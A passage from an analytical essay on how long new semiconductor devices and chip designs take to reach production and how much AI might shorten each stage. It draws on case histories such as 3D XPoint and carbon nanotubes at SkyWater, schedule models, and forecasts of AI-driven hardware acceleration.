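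Demand for nanosheet transistors again came late, because FinFETs remained good enough down to about 5 nm. Elektor's *World record* (2017) reported that IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries had announced a nanosheet process in June 2017. Two years later, Ye and colleagues expected limited production around 2020. SemiWiki's *Wiki Tag* dates the start of Samsung's mass production to June 2022. Production slipped by about two years after the device worked and a customer wanted it, so the delay probably reflects the difficulty of manufacturing. TSMC waited until late 2025, and yields on these processes are still rising.

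### Spin-transfer magnetic memory

This memory stores each bit in the direction of a tiny magnet, and a current of electrons with aligned spins flips the magnet. The physicists John Slonczewski and Luc Berger independently predicted the effect in 1996. Researchers first used it to switch the type of magnetic cell suited to memory in 2004, and Sony presented a 4-kilobit array in December 2005.

The main obstacle was the current needed to write a bit. A large current requires a large transistor beside each cell, which makes the memory expensive, and wears out the thin insulator inside the cell. Making the magnet easier to flip would lower the current, but heat would then flip it and erase the data. Better insulators made of magnesium oxide helped from 2004. In 2010 a group at Tohoku University in Japan showed cells whose magnets pointed up or down instead of sideways, which can keep their data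 for as long with a smaller writing current.

The American company Everspin introduced a 64-megabit chip in 2012. A typical DRAM chip, the kind used for a computer's main memory, held about 64 times as much, so only buyers who needed fast memory that keeps its data without power had much reason to pay for Everspin's. Samsung began mass production of a version built into other chips in March 2019. By then the flash memory usually built into such chips had become hard to shrink below 28 nm, so foundries had a reason to offer a replacement. The 15 years between the first cell and foundry production therefore went to solving a physics problem, slow integration and a long wait for customers.

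### 3D XPoint

3D XPoint was supposed to fill the gap between DRAM, which is fast but expensive, and flash, which is cheap but slow. It stores bits in a material that changes resistance, placed where two sets of wires cross. Each cell also needs a switch that keeps current out of its neighbours. In October 2009 Intel and the memory company Numonyx showed a 64-megabit test chip with a switch that could be stacked in layers along with the memory. Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, with 128-gigabit dies, in July 2015, and in March 2017 Intel began selling drives that used it.

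Less than eight years from test chip to product is quick for a new kind of memory. The companies kept most of the development secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was spent on materials and how much on yield. The memory cost much more per bit than flash and was slower than DRAM, and customers bought too little of it to fill a factory. Micron left the business in March 2021, when its underused factory in Utah was costing it more than $400 million a year. Intel followed in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

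The device worked and passed the tests its buyers required. Flash kept getting cheaper while the device was being developed, so faster development might have helped a little, but the device would still have cost more than flash.

### Carbon nanotubes at SkyWater

A carbon nanotube is a cylinder of carbon about one nanometre across, and some kinds can serve as the channel of a transistor that uses much less energy than a silicon one. The physicist Cees Dekker recalls that clean nanotubes were hard to obtain for years after their discovery was reported in 1991. In 1996 a group at Rice University learned to make them in quantity, and within months Dekker's team measured the current through a single tube. *Room-temperature transistor based on a single carbon nanotube*, by Tans, Verschueren and Dekker, reported the first nanotube transistor in May 1998.

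For the next 20 years researchers mostly made nanotube transistors in small numbers in university laboratories. The foundry SkyWater began to bring them into a factory in 2018, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a DARPA programme worth $61 million, less than the price of one EUV machine.

Researchers then overcame some of the obstacles quickly. In the laboratory, they had left each wafer in a bath of nanotubes for 48 hours. Ham, writing for MIT in 2020, describes how they cut this to 150 seconds by letting the wafer dry from time to time. The experiments were simple, and someone could presumably have done them ten years earlier, but the factory's requirements gave the researchers a reason to look for a faster method. Mindy Bishop of the MIT team explained that a company can't leave a wafer in a beaker for a week, as a university laboratory can.

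Other problems took longer. In August 2020, SkyWater (2020) announced a second phase devoted to quality, yield, performance and density. Yu (2024), in *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, had to replace a metal-patterning method that doesn't scale to advanced processes. In December 2025, Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) announced a SkyWater prototype with stacked layers of memory and logic, which performed about four times as well as comparable flat chips. The work at SkyWater had begun more than seven years earlier, on 200 mm wafers and a 90 to 130 nm process. If a wafer with 30 layers takes 45 to 60 days to make, a factory could make more than 40 in a row in those seven years.

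Reliability is still a problem for ordinary logic. In *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, Yu, Srimani and Shulaker (2024) note that researchers had already built a 16-bit processor and SRAM arrays from nanotubes, but the transistors' reliability was still poorly understood. Yu and colleagues left some transistors in air for 90 days. The threshold voltage of a typical one shifted by about 450 millivolts, apparently because of water from the air. A layer of silicon nitride reduced the shift to 54 millivolts. Testing each new coating this way takes another 90 days, although several can be tested at once.

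They also measured the drift caused by voltage on the gate. With a constant 1.2 volts at 125 °C, the threshold moved by 100 millivolts in about a tenth of a second. When the voltage was on for only a fifth of the time, reaching that limit took more than 10,000 times as much stress time, or over 1,000 seconds (17 minutes). But silicon chips at 90 nm normally use 1.2 volts, so the test did not greatly exaggerate the voltage. Heat did not increase the long-term drift either, although it usually does in silicon. A hotter test may therefore save little time, and engineers will need another way to predict ten years of use. Yu found these transistors as reliable as silicon ones for selecting memory cells, possibly because they carry voltage only briefly in that role.

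### Research delay and manufacturing delay

The histories can be divided roughly at the point where a company began adapting the device to a factory. For FinFETs that date isn't public, so the table uses the time Intel spent on its high-k transistor as an estimate for its 22 nm FinFET process.

| Device | Research and waiting | Development for manufacturing | What took most of the earlier period |
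|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | 5 years | 4 years | Finding materials and a way to deposit them |
| FinFET | 8 years | 4 years | Flat transistors were still good enough |
| Nanosheet | 11 years | 5 years | Finding the right shape, then lack of need |
| Spin-transfer memory | 6 years | 9 years | Reducing the writing current |
| 3D XPoint | 7 years in total | Included in the total | Not public |
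| Carbon nanotube | 20 years | 8 years so far | Little money, no factory involved |

Without 3D XPoint, about 60 percent of the time passed before factory development started. The share is similar without nanotubes. AI or more spending could have shortened much of this period, although some of it went to experiments. Intel, for example, spent two years making and measuring capacitors that failed. Better ideas would have saved time by making many of those samples unnecessary.

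If a new device needs ten learning cycles in a row, the times calculated earlier of 139 days per cycle and 236 days for qualification add up to four and a half years. This matches the four or five years of factory development for the three silicon transistors. With the minimum times of about seven weeks to make a wafer, one week to measure it and three months for qualification, the programme takes 1.8 years, provided that any long ageing tests can run alongside. The match suggests that repeated fabrication and testing could plausibly fill most of the factory development period at the usual pace. It doesn't prove that Intel or Samsung needed ten cycles, because Intel's 45 nm wafers had fewer layers and shorter cycle times, and its teams ran many lots at once. Repeated fabrication and testing also can't explain the 8 to 20 years that came before factory development for FinFETs, nanosheets and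 nanotubes.

Chipmakers also have good reasons to wait before adopting new devices. Transistors with channels made of two-dimensional materials, only a few atoms thick, are a current example. Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, identified growing the material on a whole wafer as the main unsolved problem. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer*, reported in June that the research centre imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML had built both types of transistor on a 300 mm wafer with standard production tools, and that 94 percent of the devices worked. That is impressive for research, but if failures were independent, only 0.2 percent of circuits with 100 such transistors would work.

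Koch and Patel thought Intel's success with silicon might postpone these materials further. Intel had made a silicon transistor with a gate only 6 nanometres long, when many engineers had put the practical limit at about 10. As long as silicon keeps improving, a company that switches early takes on years of yield and reliability problems for a small gain. If AI also helps engineers improve silicon, it could delay the replacement even while speeding up research on it.

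### Failures that few people remember

Six cases are too few for reliable averages, and they aren't a random sample. Four of the six reached the market and stayed there, which is surely far better than the usual record of new devices. Few people would include a device like Micron's NVDRAM in a table of device histories. Micron presented it in late 2023 as a memory about as fast as DRAM that kept its data without power. A year later Micron had neither turned it into a product nor shown it again at the same conference, according to Koch and Patel, who suspected that cost and difficulty in scaling were the reasons. The development of high-k devices also included a now-forgotten failure, a gate made of nickel and silicon that nearly everyone had given up on by late 2006.

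Leaving out failures makes development look more certain than it is. The choice of starting date can also make it look slower than it is, because historians look for the earliest ancestor of a successful device. Counting from a single laboratory sample from 1990 adds 16 years during which hardly anyone was trying to manufacture the device. The manufacturing periods are less affected by this problem, but they come from companies that could choose when to announce a result. Intel, for example, had a working high-k transistor for months before announcing it.

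### The decade-long estimate

People in the industry often say that a new material takes ten years to reach volume production. At a panel in Las Vegas in January 2026, Suresh Rajaraman, an executive at the materials supplier EMD Electronics, said that moving a material from laboratory discovery to high-volume manufacturing can take a decade or more, according to McKinsey, whose partner moderated the discussion. In the same account, he made the weaker claim that it had "sometimes" taken ten years. He listed no materials or dates to support his estimate, and his company has an interest in the subject because it presents its use of AI as a remedy for these long timelines.

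The high-k insulator fits the ten-year estimate. It reached volume production nine years after Chau's project began, or about 12 years after Intel's first research in the mid-1990s. But the estimate describes how long companies have taken, including wrong turns and waiting, and is much longer than the minimum time. Rajaraman said that EMD uses AI to find new molecules, predict how materials will behave in a factory and look for patterns in manufacturing data. He gave no figure for the time saved so far. Finding molecules faster shortens only the research period, while a good prediction of factory behaviour could also save learning cycles.

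## How much of the total development time AI could remove

Past development times include many things that AI can't affect, so even a very fast AI system may save little of the total. The saving depends on how much of the schedule AI can shorten and whether the company can avoid some of the rest.

### Amdahl's law for calendars

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps little if the other parts take as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to a project schedule. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole project becomes

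$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast. If a fifth of the time can't shrink, $f$ is 0.8, and the project can become at most five times as fast, however good the AI is. Making the other four fifths ten times as fast gives an overall speedup of 3.6. Wang works through a less favourable case, in which writing the design takes 20 percent of the time. Doing that 20 times as fast makes the project only 1.235 times as fast.

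The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. Wang points out that speeding up a step may save no time if its result then just waits for a review or a free slot on a testing tool. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. If AI makes some wafer runs unnecessary, total development time could fall below the part of the schedule that fabrication takes up today.

### Three scenarios for chip projects

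Wang uses the same kind of calculation to explore what AI might do for hardware projects between about 2027 and 2031. The inputs below are for a chip taken to qualified silicon.

| Stage | Share of present schedule | Speedup, conservative | Speedup, central | Speedup, most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 15% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
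| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 20% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
| Tests of the finished chip and qualification | 10% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Wang adds 3 percent of the original schedule for the extra work of recording evidence and approving changes. In the central case, the share of the schedule that remains is

$$0.03 + \frac{0.15}{4} + \frac{0.35}{2} + \frac{0.20}{1.25} + \frac{0.20}{1.03} + \frac{0.10}{1.2} \approx 0.68$$

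so the project is 32 percent shorter. The conservative case gives 14 percent and the most favourable 50 percent. Wang calls the inputs hypothetical and took neither the shares nor the speedups from industry data. The results show how a schedule responds to assumptions, and nobody should quote them as a forecast.

These estimates are still useful for seeing where the time goes. In the central case, half of the gross saving comes from verification and debugging, and less than one percentage point comes from manufacturing. If design, verification and integration took no time and the last two stages did not change, a third of the schedule would remain.

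Suppliers of design software advertise much larger gains. According to Wang, Cadence cut one validation loop from five weeks to less than a day, and Synopsys reports producing a validated design up to 50 times as fast in a selected workflow. If both design and verification were 50 times as fast in the central case, the whole project would be only 52 percent shorter, because the other stages would speed up much less.

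The scenarios don't count redesigns separately, and avoiding them might save more time than speeding up any one step. Wang cites a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group in which only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with first silicon and 75 percent ran late. A redesign that takes two months for masks and four for wafers adds six months. If the other 86 percent of projects each needed one, the average delay across all projects would be about five months, and halving the number of redesigns would save about two and a half. The true average is probably smaller, because some faults need only a few new masks or a software change. A more thorough check before tape-out can therefore get the chip finished sooner, even if the check itself takes longer.

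Late in the development of NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, TSMC found a problem in a die that connects two of them. NVIDIA had to change the design and have TSMC repeat a production test. TechPowerUp reported that significant shipments were not expected until the first quarter of 2025, although NVIDIA said production was on track to increase before the end of 2024.

### An illustrative calendar for a new device

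A new device spends much more of its development time in the factory than a new chip design does. As an illustration in round numbers, suppose the device needs twelve learning cycles in a row, each with four months of fabrication and one month of analysis. After those cycles, qualification takes 236 days, as in the earlier calendar. Instant analysis would shorten qualification by ten days, and cutting fabrication to 50 days would shorten it by 70.

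| Case | Learning cycles | Qualification | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 60 months | 8 months | 68 months | 1 |
| Instant analysis | 48 months | 7 months | 55 months | 1.2 |
| Half as many cycles | 30 months | 8 months | 38 months | 1.8 |
| Instant analysis and half as many cycles | 24 months | 7 months | 31 months | 2.2 |
| 50-day fabrication without AI | 32 months | 5 months | 37 months | 1.8 |
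| All three | 10 months | 5 months | 15 months | 4.5 |

Instant analysis alone saves less than a fifth of the development time. Halving the number of cycles saves much more, and a faster factory without any AI saves about as much as that. The programme runs more than four times as fast only if the company has both the AI and the faster factory.

The number of cycles is the most important assumption about AI and has the weakest evidence. In the etching contest, an engineer and an algorithm working together halved the cost but, by the earlier estimate, cut the number of consecutive batches by only 19 percent. A similar cut here would leave about ten cycles, and with instant analysis the programme would take 47 months instead of 31.

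Long ageing tests also matter more once everything else is faster. Suppose engineers settle on the device's materials three cycles before the end and then start a 47-week test at moderate temperature. At the present pace, those three cycles take 15 months, so the test finishes in time. In the fastest case they take only five months, and the company has to wait almost six more before it can start its qualification lots. This raises the fastest case's total development time from 15 months to 21. If the device were a memory that engineers had to test for $10^{15}$ writes per cell at 100 nanoseconds each, that test would take more than twice as long as the rest of the programme.

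The calendar starts when a company takes the device into a factory. Intel's high-k transistor needed about five years of research before that. Adding five years to the development time at the present pace gives almost 11 years. If AI cut the research to one year, made analysis instant and halved the number of cycles, the total would be 3.6 years, about a third as long. Development could take much longer if no chipmaker needed the device yet, as happened with the FinFET.

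### A new design on an existing process

A company that designs a chip for an existing process avoids most of these learning cycles. Computing and engineering work make up a larger share of its schedule, so AI can shorten more of it. Ning and colleagues model the time needed for layout and its checks as proportional to the number of transistors that are both unique and unverified. A processor with a hundred identical cores needs this work only for one core and the connections between cores, and reusing blocks from earlier chips reduces the work further.

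AI has already greatly shortened some design tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports that a single graphics processor can now move a library of 2,500 to 3,000 basic circuits, such as logic gates, to a new process overnight. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said that AI was still not close to designing a processor on its own. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that designed an accelerator for a single data-compression algorithm in about 80 hours. This is a much smaller task than designing a complete AI processor, but it includes decisions about the chip's overall structure, which an earlier version of the system had struggled with.

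The next step, from first data preparation to finished masks, takes two to three months for the most advanced processes, according to *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI processor. The following calendar uses two months. Its first column assumes 18 months of design, the low end of the usual range, and its second assumes the nine months that OpenAI reported for Jalapeño.

| Step | Usual pace | Nine-month design | Two-month design and priority wafers |
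|---|---|---|---|
| Design to tape-out | 18 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| Masks | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Wafers, packaging and qualification | 8 months | 8 months | 5.5 months |
| Total | 28 months | 19 months | 9.5 months |

The nine-month design shortens the project by about a third, which is close to Wang's central case. In the last column, the project is two thirds shorter. None of the columns includes a redesign or the time to build up production volume.

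Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, considers it credible that development will take a third as long as it does now, and expects many projects to fit into six to nine months. Chen is a senior architect at Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips, and reports that design problems that used to take weeks or even a quarter of a year to fix now often take days. By the figures above, the prediction is plausible for a new design on an existing process if design takes only two months and the wafers have priority, because the total is then 9.5 months, about a third of 28.

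Six months is harder to reach, because in the last column the first packaged samples arrive after about six and a half months, and the stress tests begin only after that. Chen also writes that the turnaround of test chips is moving from months towards days. This can't apply to complete wafers from an advanced process, because a 70-layer wafer would take more than two weeks even at Trecenti's fastest pace. It may apply to designs running on reprogrammable chips, which need no new wafers. Chen gives no data from particular projects.

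### Whether the remaining delays can shrink

All these timelines are based on today's equipment or a factory like the one Rapidus is planning. Much better AI might invent faster equipment, and forecasters disagree about how much difference this would make.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, considers what would happen if AI did all the research at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. It estimates that fitting a new technology into existing factories would take months, producing a stock of new chips would take many months, and building new factories would take years. It adds that these delays might shrink as AI improves.

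A reader objected that improvements to ASML's machines should take longer than months because they often require new factories, and one of the researchers agreed. Their essay also recognises that the delays differ. A factory can often start making a new chip design at once, but someone has to build and install a new lithography machine first, and discoveries in materials science can take longer still to reach a product. An estimate of months therefore fits a new chip design much better than a new device.

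Forethought gives two reasons why the slowest steps don't have to set the overall pace. One is that AI would speed up the quick steps first, and that progress would then help shorten the slow ones. The other is that basic materials science has contributed less to better chips than chip design and ASML's research have. The second reason may hold for computing as a whole, but it doesn't help a company trying to introduce a new material.

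The first reason is sound in principle, and Trecenti is some evidence for it, because its engineers cut the time per layer by redesigning machines and recipes. But changes that shorten later delays may themselves take a long time to make. Suppose a company starts developing a device in an existing factory and starts building a faster factory at the same time. With instant analysis and half as many cycles, the device is qualified after 31 months. The new factory opens after three to four years, so only later devices would benefit.

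*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is much more pessimistic. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. The post suggests that even with AGI and humanoid robots, the growth rate of chip manufacturing might rise by only 20 to 30 percent over two to three years. A growth rate of 10 percent a year, for example, would become 12 to 13 percent. The reasons include lead times of 12 to 18 months for lithography machines, the need to run real wafers to improve yield, and physical processes that take a fixed time, such as reliability tests and the curing of concrete.

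These are good reasons to expect factory capacity to grow slowly. They are weaker evidence about how soon a new device could be ready, because a development team needs few wafers and can use existing machines. The post is right that even a perfect analyst has to collect data from wafers, but a better analyst needs fewer rounds of data collection. Fixed durations also vary greatly, and the 1,000-hour stress test is a small part of a programme that now lasts more than five years.

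Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues more generally for a limit. Ord studies feedback loops in which better AI helps to build better AI, and how long each cycle takes. A cycle can take anywhere from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for designing a successor to EUV lithography. Ord expects that AI could shorten each cycle by a substantial factor, but only down to some minimum.

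A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord discusses, shows why the minimum matters. Suppose computers do all the research needed to double computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The faster computers then need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would have happened after four years.

Now suppose that six of the original 24 months are fabrication and testing, which can't shrink. Only the other 18 months halve each time.

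| Doubling | Without a minimum | With a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 15 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 8.3 months |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 7.1 months |

After four years, this version has completed two doublings and almost finished a third. It can never complete more than two a year, so each doubling takes at least six months. That is roughly how long it takes to get the first samples of a new design on an existing process, but a new device takes far longer.

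Such a minimum limits how often hardware can improve, but not how much it improves each time. If AI found a design that was four times as fast instead of twice, one generation would achieve what used to take two. Ord also notes that growth could remain exponential with a fixed time per generation, as long as each generation brought the same percentage gain. So even with a firm limit on development time, computing could still progress rapidly until designers run out of large improvements.

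Nobody has measured the shortest possible development time. Forethought points out that the number of fruit flies, and so of fly brains, can double in days, which shows that physics allows some kinds of computing hardware to multiply quickly. But as Forethought acknowledges, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. Flies also grow by chemical processes unlike those of a chip factory, so the example doesn't show when a factory could make general-purpose chips as fast.

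Chan and colleagues cite an economic model by Davidson and others in which progress could accelerate if both software and hardware research were automated fast enough, even though some tasks resist automation. They add that there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow progress. The most useful data for chips would be the number and length of learning cycles in real programmes, which companies rarely publish.

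### Ways round the limits, and what they cost

Companies can shorten some delays without any new invention by spending more or accepting more risk. Negele found that more spending could probably shorten the time from tape-out to mass production, and considers this important because new processors are used to develop the AI that helps design later processors.

How much a company should spend to save time depends on how much profit it would gain. The company that paid TSMC $2.5 million to get a lot ten days sooner paid $250,000 a day. A chip that will earn $1 billion a year in profit earns about $2.7 million a day, so the fee would be well worth paying if it brought all sales forward by ten days. But one fast lot contains at most 25 wafers, so it can bring forward the first tests but not the volume production that earns the profit, which still has to wait in the ordinary queue. The company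 also gains less if its customers would have bought the same chips ten days later.

Running experiments in parallel uses more wafers but can save whole learning cycles, as the earlier model of hidden faults showed. A company can do the same with chip designs by taping out two versions at once, one more cautious than the other. The hot-lot fee was less than 20 percent of the cost of the masks, so a second set would have cost at least $12.5 million. That is a reasonable price for avoiding a six-month redesign if the two versions don't have the same fault. Ning and colleagues also calculated the effect of making the same design on more than one process at once. The fastest combination reached the market 8 percent sooner than production on the cheapest process alone and cost only 1.6 percent more.

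Choosing an older manufacturing process can save much more time. Ning and colleagues report that re-releasing a chip on an older process can reduce its time to market by 73 to 116 percent. A reduction of more than 100 percent is impossible, so they presumably mean that the most advanced processes take 73 to 116 percent longer, in which case the older process would save 42 to 54 percent. According to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), several foundries have ample capacity for older processes, which also cost less and cause fewer manufacturing surprises. It also recommends reserving capacity during the design phase and using standard memory and packaging, so that only the die is new.

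Developing a new device on an older process can also save time. If the twelve learning cycles use wafers with 30 layers instead of 70, each fabrication run takes 45 to 60 days, and all twelve cycles take 30 to 36 months instead of 60. SkyWater's work on nanotubes and Intel's early work on high-k insulators both used older processes. But the company later has to make the device work at a smaller size, and may lose much of the time it saved.

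*ZettaLith* instead proposes using a new process before its yield is good. Its design consists of many identical units and needs only about 40 percent of a wafer's area to work. *ZettaLith* argues that the design could therefore go into production on TSMC's A14 process in 2027, when TSMC plans to make only small batches. But spare units do little against systematic faults, and a defect-tolerant design doesn't make the foundry's reliability tests finish any sooner.

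| Way round | Possible saving | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority lots | 10 to 12 weeks per trip through the factory | About $250,000 a day in one 5 nm case | Few slots, and longer waits for other lots |
| Several fixes in each cycle | 20 cycles fall to 7 if 30% of fixes work and the team tries five at once | Many more test wafers | All the fixes rest on the same wrong idea |
| Two chip designs at once | About six months if one fails | At least $12.5 million for masks at 5 nm | Both designs have the same fault |
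| Older process | 42 to 54% of time to market | Larger or slower chips that use more power | The product can't compete |
| Design that tolerates low yield | 12 to 18 months, according to *ZettaLith* | Silicon area for spares | Systematic faults or unfinished reliability tests |
| Volume production before test results | About four months | Expected loss of $10 million in the earlier example | The company scraps the wafers or ships chips that fail early |

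AI could make several of these choices safer. For example, a good prediction of whether a chip will pass qualification lowers the expected cost of starting volume production early. Starting early would save the company four months, even though the tests would take as long as before.

### What AI could shorten at each step

The steps overlap, so their durations don't add up to the length of a project. The last column rates the evidence for how much time AI could save and how much would remain.

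| Step | Present duration | What AI can shorten | What remains | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on a new device | 5 to 20 years in the cases with a known split, including waiting for demand | Search for materials and choice of experiments | Making and measuring samples, and finding a customer who needs the device | Weak: few measured savings |
| Chip design on an existing process | 18 to 24 months | Most of the work | Decisions about what to build, and final approval | Moderate: large savings on single tasks, and one fast project that also reused older logic |
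| Masks | 2 to 3 months | Computing the patterns | Writing, inspecting and repairing the masks | Strong for computing, weak for the total |
| Wafer fabrication | 15 to 20 weeks | Some of the queueing | 5 to 7 weeks with present equipment, perhaps 2 to 4 in a factory built for speed | Good for the role of queues, weak for what AI saves |
| Learning cycles for a new device | About 5 years in the illustration | Analysis, and the number of cycles | A trip through the factory for each fault that nobody foresaw | Moderate for single process steps, weak for a whole process |
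| Yield ramp | A year or more | Finding causes, and avoiding wrong diagnoses | 50 to 120 days to confirm each fix, with several fixes at once | Weak: no public comparison with and without AI |
| Standard qualification | About 8 months, including wafers | Reports, diagnosis of failures and perhaps the end of some tests | About 3 months | Strong for the test times, weak for replacing tests with predictions |
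| Ageing tests for a new device | 4 to 11 months at moderate temperature, over 3 years for $10^{15}$ writes | The later part, if early damage predicts it | Most of the test for a first generation | Moderate for known damage, very weak for unknown damage |
| New factory | 3 to 4 years | Planning and design | Construction, and delivery of machines | Weak |
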